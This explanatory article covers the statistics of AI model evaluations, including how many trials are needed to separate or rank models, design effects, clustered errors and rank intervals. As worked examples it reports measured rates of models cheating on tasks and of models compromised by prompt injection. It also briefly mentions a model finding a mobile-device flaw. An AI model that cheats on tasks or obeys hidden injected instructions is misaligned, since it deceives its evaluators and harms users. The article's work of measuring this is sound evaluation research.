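If the tracker's scores were the true rates, the two-sample formula would require about 340 independent runs per model to distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, from Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Distinguishing 4.1% from 8.0% would take about 580 runs per model. The first figure is a little low because GPT-6.2 Astra would be expected to cheat in fewer than three of its 340 runs, which is too few for the formula's bell-curve approximation to be accurate. An exact test would need closer to 400.

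The press reports give the rates but not the number of runs, though the rates suggest a minimum. If each model ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a score that rounds to 4.1% requires at least 27 runs per scenario. The smallest number that fits all the rates quoted here and in the earlier account of the tracker is 30 per scenario, or 750 runs per model. This is only an inference, and it fails if Gray Swan dropped some runs or gave scenarios different weights.

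The published intervals show how precise the scores are, whatever the number of runs. The interval that Faisal reported for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce, well short of 340 or 580. If there really were 750 runs, most of the loss of precision is probably due to runs of the same scenario having similar results.

With the precision of 140 independent runs per model, a model's true rate would have to be about 13.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a model with a true rate of 4.1%. Comparing the models scenario by scenario could detect smaller differences, since they all faced the same scenarios. But the models' separate intervals give little support for the exact order among the lowest rates.

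Large gaps take far fewer trials to detect. By the two-sample formula, 14 independent runs per model would be enough to separate 8.0% from Grok 4.7's 50.9%. The contrast is greater in the tracker's results for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. If a trial is one series of up to 15 attacks, five independent trials per model would separate Carbon from Nemotron 94% of the time, but separating Carbon from Argon would take about 92,000 trials per model.

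### What small banks do well

A few dozen trials can therefore be plenty when models behave very differently. CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found much larger gaps than Gray Swan did among the most honest models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. By the two-sample formula, separating first place from second would take about 34 independent trials per model, and separating second place from the models at 75% about 26. Separating 75% from 78% would take about 3,100. (Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 11% here and 4.1% in Gray Swan's tracker, a reminder that a cheating rate depends on the tasks.)

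A few dozen trials are also usually enough to find failures that happen fairly often. A model that misbehaves in 10% of trials has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30. For a developer who wants to find and fix problems, that may be enough. The chance falls to 26% if the model misbehaves in only 1% of trials, so 30 trials are a poor way to look for rare failures unless the evaluator chooses tasks likely to provoke them.

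One verified example is enough to show that a model *can* do something. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report by the security company Irregular, describes how the model found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. The discovery shows, without a significance test, that the model can find such a flaw, but it gives almost no information about how often the model would find another.

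The same report includes a bank of ten long hacking scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, which is strong evidence of broad ability at attacks of this kind. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a similar gap would appear on other scenarios depends on how consistent it was across these ten. If the evaluator counts the scenarios on which each model did better, and there are no ties, GPT-6 Astra would have to lead on at least nine for the difference to be significant, because a lead on eight gives a p-value of 0.11.

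## When do more trials stop adding information?

If Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra a thousand more times on the same ten hacking scenarios, it would learn a lot about those scenarios but little about how the model would do on others. The sample sizes given so far assume independent trials. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, because the task is equally hard each time. Results on different tasks from the same source are also related, though less strongly. In both cases, an extra trial adds less information than a trial on an unrelated task would, and eventually it adds almost none.

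### Why repeated attempts reach a limit

Repeating attempts reduces only the part of a score's variance that comes from the model's inconsistency, as Miller showed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for M tasks with K attempts at each. The variance of the score is

(τ² + v/K)/M

where τ² measures how much the model's success rate varies from task to task, and v is the average variance of a single attempt. Extra attempts shrink only v/K, so the standard error never falls below τ/√M.

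The researchers simulated 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the same assumption as in Miller's example, and 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct calculation gave 7.3. For tasks like these, the formula predicts the following standard errors on average:

| Design | Trials | Standard error (points) |
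|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 attempt each | 20 | 11.2 |
| 20 tasks, 5 attempts each | 100 | 7.6 |
| 20 tasks, 20 attempts each | 400 | 6.8 |
| 20 tasks, 100 attempts each | 2,000 | 6.5 |
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 100 | 5.0 |
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 400 | 2.5 |

Attempting 100 tasks once each gives a more precise score than attempting 20 tasks 100 times each, and takes a twentieth of the trials. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then varying the wording of the prompt.

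For a claim about the bank's own tasks, τ² drops out of the formula and there is no such limit.

### When repeats are worth having

Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison. They can't remove the variation across tasks in the difference between the models' success rates (ω² in Miller's formula), but this variation is often small because models with similar scores tend to do poorly on the same tasks.

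*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of tasks. On the 164 tasks of HumanEval, an unpaired comparison with one attempt per task needs a gap of about 11 points for significance. Pairing the results by task reduces this to 8 points, and also making many attempts per task reduces it to between 2 and 4.

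The number of attempts worth running per task depends on how much the randomness of the answers contributes to the standard error, relative to the choice of tasks. On a 500-problem mathematics test, Wang found that randomness contributed roughly twice as much. At a ratio of two to one, four attempts per task make the two contributions equal, after which even unlimited attempts can cut the standard error by only another 29%. For two versions of one model in the middle of training, the ratio was about six to one, so reaching the same point would take about 36 attempts per task.

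Lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is no substitute for repeating trials. On a test of code reasoning, Wang found that a lower temperature left the total noise about the same but moved much of it into the part that repeats can't remove. These measurements cover only tests with right and wrong answers and don't account for tasks that share a source.

### Tasks that share a source

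The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the results from one source are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between sources:

ρ = variance between sources / (variance between sources + variance within sources)

If ρ is 0, tasks from one source are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, the model either passes every task from a source or fails them all. The correlation between two models' results is a different quantity, although it has the same symbol.

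Suppose each source supplies m tasks and each result has variance σ². If the results were independent, their total would have a variance of mσ². When they share a source, each of the m(m − 1) ways of pairing one result with another adds a further ρσ², so the variance becomes mσ² multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and notes that the average number of tasks per source is a reasonable value for m when sources have different numbers of tasks. Confidence intervals widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of counted trials by the design effect gives the *effective number of trials*, which is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision.

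If 100 mathematics problems are made from 10 templates and ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so the problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. One problem per template already gives most of that, with an effective number of 10. Two per template give 11.5, and five give 12.6. Even a hundred per template, or 1,000 problems in all, would give only about 13.5, because the effective number can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ.

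The sample sizes from the two-model formula must be multiplied by the design effect. Separating 50% from 60% takes 385 independent trials per model, but with ten problems per template it takes about 2,950 trials from 295 templates. If only ten templates exist, no number of problems per template is enough to separate the two.

Large question banks can lose just as much of their effective size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective number of about 130 questions. For a model that scores 75%, this raises the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

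The design effect for a single score does not apply to a comparison between models on shared tasks. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. With ρ = 0.26, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information about the overall rate as 407 independent answers would. But all the models received the same prompts, so comparisons between them can be paired. The study warns that applying this design effect to differences between models would be a correction in the wrong direction.

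A paired comparison needs the ρ of the task-by-task differences instead. Kotawala calculated it for nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, treating the test's 14 subjects as sources. The median ρ was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that still gave a design effect of 1.9. Two of the pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5 because most of the gap between the models came from a few subjects.

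### Correcting the standard error

A *clustered standard error* allows for shared sources without a separate estimate of ρ. For each source, the evaluator adds up how far each result lies above or below the overall score. If D is the total for one source and n is the number of trials, the standard error is

√(sum of D² over all sources)/n

D is small when results within a source are unrelated, because the highs and lows mostly cancel, and large when the results rise and fall together. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same formula to the differences between their results.

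Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, the ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500 translated questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10.

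Some evaluators already account for similarity between questions or tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways, and treats them as 30 independent units instead of 180. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, resamples families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. It also gives each task in a large family less weight, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

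These methods work badly with very few sources because they use the sources in the test to estimate how much sources differ. With only one source, the deviations above and below the mean cancel exactly, so D and the standard error are both zero.

### A hundred problems from ten templates

The value of 0.74 for ρ comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), a study of how much precision an evaluation loses when its problems come from fewer sources. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school mathematics questions into 250 templates, each with many variants. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each template 64 times.

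Qiu then drew 1,000 evaluations from these answers for each of four designs. The designs differed only in the number of templates. Every evaluation had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty levels, and 16 attempts per problem.

| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 | 99% |
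| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, but with ten templates it missed the true score about half the time, even though each evaluation had 1,600 trials. Its width therefore gave no indication that it was unreliable. If two equally good models were each tested on a different set of ten templates, their scores would differ by about ten points on average.

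The standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.5, but the square root of the design effect is only 2.8. The two differ because 100 templates are a large share of the 250 available, and scores from such a large share vary less than the simple formula assumes. This also explains why 99% of the intervals in that design contained the true score. When Qiu accounted for the limited number of templates, the calculation predicted a factor of 3.49, and the factor measured on questions not used for the prediction was 3.52.

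ρ is high partly because each problem was attempted 16 times, which averages out most of the randomness in its result. With one attempt per problem, ρ would be lower, so the figure of 13 effective problems applies to problems attempted 16 times each.

The source of a task mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 code repositories. Across 129 publicly reported systems, the median ρ was 0.034, probably because tasks in one repository differ far more than variants of one mathematics problem. Forty tasks drawn at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, while 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave 9.0. The two-repository sample gave about as much information as 26 random tasks, a much smaller loss than on GSM-Symbolic.

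Calculating ρ for the wrong grouping can also mislead. On another mathematics test, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40, which seemed to show a strong effect of shared sources. The effect disappeared once every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. An evaluator should hold that mix constant before looking for shared sources in the variation that remains.

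### Planning from earlier results

An evaluator has to choose the number of sources before running the test, when ρ for the new model is unknown. On a public benchmark, the evaluator can estimate ρ from the task-by-task results of earlier systems. The evaluator uses these results to calculate how much success rates vary between and within sources, predicts the standard deviation for each design within budget, and picks one that is precise enough.

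Qiu tested this on SWE-bench Verified. Ten randomly chosen systems were enough to predict the typical loss of precision for the other 119 to within 3%, provided the test used at least two repositories. A sample of three systems predicted it nearly as well.

Suppose an evaluator wants to use 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and keep the standard deviation to at most 4 points. The predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with 10, so 50 templates with two problems each are enough. If only 20 templates were available, doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by just 2%.

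The same estimate of ρ can correct the confidence interval afterwards. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect, between 93% and 98% of them contained the true score in the GSM-Symbolic designs with fewer templates. Intervals made by resampling whole templates from the test contained it only 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified with a single repository, intervals made by resampling the repository never contained the true score, while the widened interval did about 94% of the time.

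However, ρ can differ a lot between models. For most of the SWE-bench systems it was between 0.007 and 0.073, which gives design effects from 1.1 to 2.4 with 20 tasks per repository. An evaluator should therefore recalculate ρ from the new results. Without earlier results, a pilot study can take more model calls than the evaluation it is meant to improve. The pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 calls and a full evaluation only 1,600, so a pilot makes sense mainly for teams that will run the same test many times.

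### Judges and harnesses

Trials can also share a judge, a prompt or a harness. If one AI judge scores every trial too leniently, more trials will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With one judge and one prompt, the nominal 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, less often than at 100. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

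Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents work at a computer's command line. The data covered 22,198 trials of 17 models, but the published intervals reflected only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

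*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much extra tasks could improve rankings of models on agent benchmarks. It measures reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. The data for each of nine benchmarks covered only two or three harnesses, and some models did better with one harness than another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10, and on one test of web browsing only from 0.148 to 0.153. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

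### Eleven worlds

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on long chains of requests to simulated online services. The software company Postman, where the researchers work, built the test from 13 "worlds", each with its own services and storyline. The headline result uses the longest task, a chain of 20 steps, in each of the 11 worlds that have one. Every model attempted it five times per world, for 55 runs per model and 1,045 in all. (The researchers left one further model unranked because a safety filter blocked most of its runs.)

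GPT-5.5 came first with 72.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini last with 43.6%. Wan and colleagues calculated 90% confidence intervals by resampling whole worlds, and the intervals of all 19 models overlapped. GPT-5.5's interval was 45.5% to 90.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini's was 23.6% to 63.6%. Treating the 55 runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide, roughly 63% to 83% and 33% to 55%, and the two models would have looked clearly different.

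The width of GPT-5.5's interval implies a design effect of about five, the most that five runs per world can produce. Its 55 runs gave as much information as about 11 independent trials, one for each world. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent, so its repeated runs added a little more information, for a total equivalent to about 17 independent trials. Separating 72.7% from 43.6% takes about 40 independent trials per model, according to the two-sample formula.

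A paired comparison, world by world, would be more sensitive, but only nine of the 11 worlds could show a difference, because no model passed the longest task in the other two. By the same kind of count as for the ten hacking scenarios, one model would have to win at least eight of the nine, with no ties, for a significant result. More runs in the same worlds could reduce the number of ties, but one model would still need to win in nearly all of the worlds.

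The five runs per task were more useful for measuring consistency. Across all 467 tasks in the bank, the share that a model passed at least once in five attempts varied little between models, from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share that it passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Wan and colleagues estimate that luck alone would produce a spread of about seven points if tasks were independent, and somewhat more because tasks share worlds. The observed spread was 44 points, so the models almost certainly differ in how reliably they repeat a success.

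## Why does ranking need more trials than separating?

*APIFlow-Bench* ranks 19 models. To confirm that order, an evaluator would have to separate 18 pairs of neighbours, which have the smallest gaps between them. An evaluation can therefore have plenty of trials to tell the best model from the worst but far too few to rank the models in between.

### A rank is a count

A model's true rank is one more than the number of models with a better true rate. If a model is third out of ten, two models are better than it and seven are worse, so its rank depends on nine comparisons. A complete order of ten models determines the better model in each of the 45 pairs, but the evaluator only needs to separate the nine pairs of neighbours. This is enough because if the first model is better than the second and the second is better than the third, the first must also be better than the third. All nine pairs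 must be separated, since two neighbours that the data do not separate might belong in the opposite order.

Suppose an evaluator tests four models for cheating, with 50 independent trials each. Ash cheats in 5 trials, Birch in 12, Cedar in 20 and Elm in 29, so their scores are 10%, 24%, 40% and 58%. Two models count as separated only if their scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors.

| Pair | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Separated? |
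|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 14 | 1.90 | No |
| Birch and Cedar | 16 | 1.74 | No |
| Cedar and Elm | 18 | 1.83 | No |
| Ash and Cedar | 30 | 3.69 | Yes |
| Birch and Elm | 34 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Ash and Elm | 48 | 5.88 | Yes |

The gaps between neighbours look large, but none of them is significant. The other three pairs separate easily.

These six results determine each model's *rank interval*, the range of positions consistent with the data. A model's best possible position is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. No model is significantly better than Ash, and two are significantly worse, so Ash is first or second. Birch is significantly better only than Elm, and could be anywhere from first to third. Cedar could be anywhere from second to fourth, and Elm is third or fourth.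 The evaluator can say that Ash is in the better half of the list and Elm in the worse half, but can't say which model holds any one of the four positions.

### Models that do not separate are not tied

The data do not separate Ash from Birch or Birch from Cedar, but Ash is clearly better than Cedar. The first two pairs therefore cannot both be tied, because if Ash equaled Birch and Birch equaled Cedar, Ash would equal Cedar. Failing to separate two models means only that the evaluation was too small to detect whatever difference there is.

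Statisticians often show such results with letters. Two models share a letter if, and only if, the data do not separate them:

| Model | Cheating rate | Rank interval | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10% | 1–2 | a |
| Birch | 24% | 1–3 | a, b |
| Cedar | 40% | 2–4 | b, c |
| Elm | 58% | 3–4 | c |

The letter groups can't be turned into tiers because they overlap. If the evaluator put Ash and Birch in a top tier and Cedar and Elm in a bottom one, the table would show a difference between Birch and Cedar that the data do not support. It would also hide the possibility that Birch is better than Ash.

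### Correcting for many comparisons

The usual 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison. Four models make six pairs, and each pair is another chance for luck to produce a difference. If the four models were equally good, six independent tests would produce at least one false difference 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in three of them. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 simulations. With ten equally good models, the rate would be around 60%.

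The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For six pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, instead of 0.05. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, this reduced the chance of finding any false difference to 4%.

*Holm's method*, which Sture Holm published in 1979, gives the same protection and never separates fewer pairs. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. In the cheating example, the three wide gaps have p-values below 0.001, which are small enough under both methods. The neighbours' p-values are between 0.05 and 0.1, too large even without a correction, so the rank intervals stay the same.

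Correction matters more when results are close to the threshold. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, and their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs separated before correction and three afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed the threshold in another reasonable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. No two models next to each other in the ranking separated, because the largest gap between neighbours was 1.6 points and the standard error of a difference was about 1.3.

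He also ran one overall test of whether all six models were equally good, and it decisively rejected that hypothesis (p = 0.0005). The result shows that at least one model differs from another, but not which ones differ, so it doesn't support the ranking.

The correction has to cover all the pairs, even if the evaluator plans to report only the neighbours. Nobody knows which models will be neighbours until the scores are in, so choosing those pairs involves looking at all the others. For this reason, Chandrahas corrected over all 36 pairs of nine models, although his table shows only the eight neighbouring pairs.

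Someone who has chosen a single pair in advance has a reasonable case for leaving out the correction. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996), a paper on rankings of schools and hospitals, gives the example of parents choosing between two or three local schools, who don't care how many other schools are in the table. A company choosing between two particular models is in the same position, but anyone who publishes a full ranking makes a claim about every pair in it.

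### How many trials confirm the whole order

Suppose the four models' true cheating rates are 10%, 24%, 40% and 58%. By the two-sample formula, 12 trials per model are enough to separate Ash from Elm four times out of five. Fisher's exact test needs 18 per model.

Separating adjacent models takes 110 trials per model for Ash and Birch, 130 for Birch and Cedar, and 118 for Cedar and Elm. But an evaluator who runs 130 trials of each model will confirm the whole order only a little more than half the time, because all three comparisons have to succeed in the same evaluation. Chance variation that widens one gap also tends to narrow the next. If Birch happens to cheat more than usual, its score moves away from Ash's and towards Cedar's.

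For an 80% chance of separating all three pairs of neighbours, the evaluator needs about 180 trials per model with no correction, barely more than that with Holm's method, and about 260 with Bonferroni's. Holm's method adds so few because the three wide gaps pass first, so it divides the threshold by only three, then two, then one for the neighbours. Even so, finding the full order takes at least ten times as many trials as telling the best model from the worst.

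Confirming an order is also much harder than getting it right. With 50 trials per model and these true rates, the observed order would be correct nearly 90% of the time, but all three pairs of neighbours would separate less than 4% of the time. A published ranking may well be correct without good evidence for it. But the evaluator doesn't know the true rates, and if those rates were much closer together, 50 trials per model could easily produce the same four scores.

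### How the number grows with the number of models

If K models are evenly spread over a fixed range, the gap between neighbours is the range divided by K − 1. The number of trials needed to separate two models depends on the inverse square of the gap, so the number per model grows with (K − 1)². The following table assumes true rates spread evenly from 40% to 60%.

| Models | Gap between neighbours (points) | Trials per model to separate one pair of neighbours | Trials per model to confirm the whole order |
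|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 10 | 385 | 660 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,562 | 3,900 |
| 11 | 2 | 9,804 | 36,000 |

The third column gives the number of trials needed for 80% power on a single pair, without correction. The last column gives the number needed for at least an 80% chance of separating every pair of neighbours after a Bonferroni correction. The figures in the last column grow faster than (K − 1)² because there are more pairs to correct for and more comparisons that must all succeed. Using Holm's method or pairing the results by task would lower these figures but not change the basic pattern. Ranking 11 models takes hundreds of times as many trials per model as separating the best from the worst. The total number of trials rises faster still, because there are also more models to run.

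Ranking takes the fewest trials when the models' true rates are evenly spaced. If some models are closer together than average, the closest pair determines how many trials the full order needs, and if two models have the same true rate, no number of trials is enough. Adding a model that is far better or worse than the rest adds few trials beyond its own.

Large gaps make a nearly complete order possible. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work with about 160 tasks, 34 of the 36 pairs among nine models separated after correction, and the two exceptions were both neighbours. (The correction there was a milder one, which limits the expected share of false differences among those reported instead of the chance of any false difference at all.)

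### Rank intervals and the choice of unit

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) recommend publishing rank intervals alongside scores. They build the intervals by counting significant comparisons, as in the four-model example, and correct the p-values with Holm's method.

Their intervals can offer either of two guarantees. With *marginal coverage*, the interval for any one model has at least a 95% chance of containing its true rank. With *simultaneous coverage*, there is at least a 95% chance that every model's interval contains its true rank. Simultaneous intervals are usually wider because they are corrected for all the comparisons instead of just those that involve one model. In the cheating example, the two kinds of interval are the same.

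Marginal intervals are enough for a developer who wants to know where its own model ranks, but a reader who picks the leader from a list needs simultaneous intervals. The top model's score is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck.

Neither guarantee means much until the evaluator decides what counts as one independent result. Neuhof and Benjamini showed how much this choice matters by analysing one set of MMLU scores in several ways. Each of 15 models answered 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, under 100 wordings of the prompt, which gave 570,000 answers per model.

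The first analysis treated every answer as an independent result. The models separated clearly, and their rank intervals did not overlap. The second analysis averaged each model's answers within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the independent results. The models' average scores were exactly the same, but many of the rank intervals overlapped, and three different models could have ranked fourth.

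The difference comes from the standard error. In the second analysis, the standard error reflects how much the gap between two models changes from subject to subject, and the gaps changed a lot. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, 14 or all 15 models could have been among the top three, so these subjects contributed very little to the ranking. In clinical knowledge, by contrast, the models fell into several distinct groups.

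The smaller number of units was not the main cause. The clear order returned when the researchers treated the 100 prompt wordings as the independent results, and it remained when they used only 57 of them. The models' relative performance depended much more on the subject than on the wording.

The clear order therefore holds only for these particular questions and subjects, while the overlapping order describes how the models would compare on other subjects of the same kind. Hundreds of thousands of answers can make the clear order nearly certain while barely reducing the uncertainty in the overlapping one.

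Combining several benchmarks into one ranking adds another difficulty, because a model's true rank may be first on one benchmark and eighth on another. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, propose an interval that predicts a model's rank on a new benchmark of the same general kind. In their simulations, adding more benchmarks did not narrow this interval. More data improve the estimate of how much a model's rank varies between benchmarks without reducing that variation.

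### League tables of schools and surgeons

Statisticians worked on these problems long before anyone ranked language models. In the 1990s the British government published tables of schools by exam results, and New York State published death rates for named heart surgeons. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reanalysed both kinds of data and argued that such tables should show intervals for the ranks.

For schools, they used the results of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier grades. In a random sample of 75 of these institutions, they could not separate about two thirds of the pairs. They concluded that such rankings could help find a few schools at the extremes that deserve a closer look, but could not support a final judgment on any one school.

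There was more data on each surgeon, but deaths were rare. The 17 surgeons in the reanalysis had each operated on 222 to 762 patients, and about 3% of patients in the state died. Only five of the 17 could be placed with confidence in the upper or lower half of the list. Critics of the programme had pointed out that 46% of surgeons moved from one half to the other in a single year, and blamed the way the state adjusted for patients' health. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought that so much movement was inevitable in any ranking of people who perform about equally well.

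Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed the counting method further and applied it to places in the United States. They ranked local areas by how well children from poor families do as adults. A small example with five areas shows how precision affects the result:

| Area | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Rank interval |
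|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Albany's estimate is by far the most precise, but its rank is still uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise that Jordan might really be last. Collecting more data on Albany would hardly help. Similarly, if one AI model loses many of its runs to technical failures or safety filters, the ranks of its neighbours also become less certain.

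Crowding also made places harder to rank in the full data. Rank intervals for the 50 most populous areas were fairly narrow, but when Mogstad and colleagues included every area in the country, they could rarely tell whether a place had relatively high or low mobility. They also examined an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county that helped poor families move to neighbourhoods in the top third of the local ranking by estimated mobility. The data did not show that true mobility was higher in these neighbourhoods than in the others, so some families may have moved because of statistical noise.

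One popular way to calculate rank intervals can be unreliable when models are closely matched, which is when the intervals matter most. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter suggested simulating many plausible sets of results, ranking each set, and taking the middle 95% of the ranks that an institution receives. Mogstad and colleagues explain that when this is done by bootstrapping, the intervals can be too narrow if several institutions are nearly equal. The simulated results start from the observed scores, in which chance has already separated equal institutions, so they reproduce too much of the observed order. In the simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. The counting method achieved at least 98% in both cases.

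### Two nearly equal models

One close pair of models can account for most of the trials a ranking needs. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) simulated 11 models answering 30 questions, with a known chance of success for each model on each question. Two of the models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials, confidence that their observed order was correct was typically about 87%. Reaching 95% took 199 trials, and 97.5% took 285.

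In that paper, a "trial" is one pass through all 30 questions, which is why these numbers look small for a gap of 1.3 points. If each answer counts as a trial, 80 passes are 2,400 trials per model, 199 are 5,970 and 285 are 8,550.

Even 8,550 trials would not reliably separate the two models. The 97.5% figure corresponds to the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A typical result just reaches that threshold at roughly 285 passes, so about half of all evaluations of that size would fall short. An 80% chance of separating the models takes about twice as many passes, or around 17,500 trials per model. These estimates apply only to those 30 questions.

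Hariri and colleagues also tested real models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 passes each. They counted how many passes it took for a ranking by average success rate to stop changing. For 11 models, this took an average of 27 passes on one competition and 44 on another, while on AIME 2025 the order often failed to settle within 80. For 20 models, the order did not settle on any of the four. Even a stable ranking was not necessarily correct, because the researchers judged it against the order after all 80 passes, which could itself be wrong.

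Ranking by *pass@k*, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts, took more passes. On the two competitions where the average success rate needed 27 and 44 passes, the best version of pass@k needed about 49 and 70. Both measures use the same answers, so an evaluator can save many trials by ranking on the average success rate instead.

Their way of reporting ties is less convincing. They list the models in order of score and give two neighbours the same rank if the gap between them is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm would all tie for first, even though Elm cheats nearly six times as often as Ash. With the threshold of 1.645 that they use for 95% confidence, the four models would get four different ranks. Comparing every pair, as rank intervals do, avoids the four-way tie, but it would still give four different ranks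 at the looser threshold because all six gaps exceed it.

### Ranking only the models that separate

Another solution is to leave out models until every remaining pair of neighbours separates. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) did this because it needed a correct ranking to compare each new ranking with. The paper tested whether giving weak models part of the solution to a problem would make them easier to rank.

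They started with 32 models tested on 60 AIME problems and 25 models tested on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They called a pair of models "certified" if the confidence interval for their difference excluded zero after a Bonferroni correction over all pairs in the pool. They then found the longest chain of models in which every neighbouring pair was certified, and kept its seven weakest models. Because the correction covered every pair, they could choose the chain after seeing the results without weakening the correction's guarantee.

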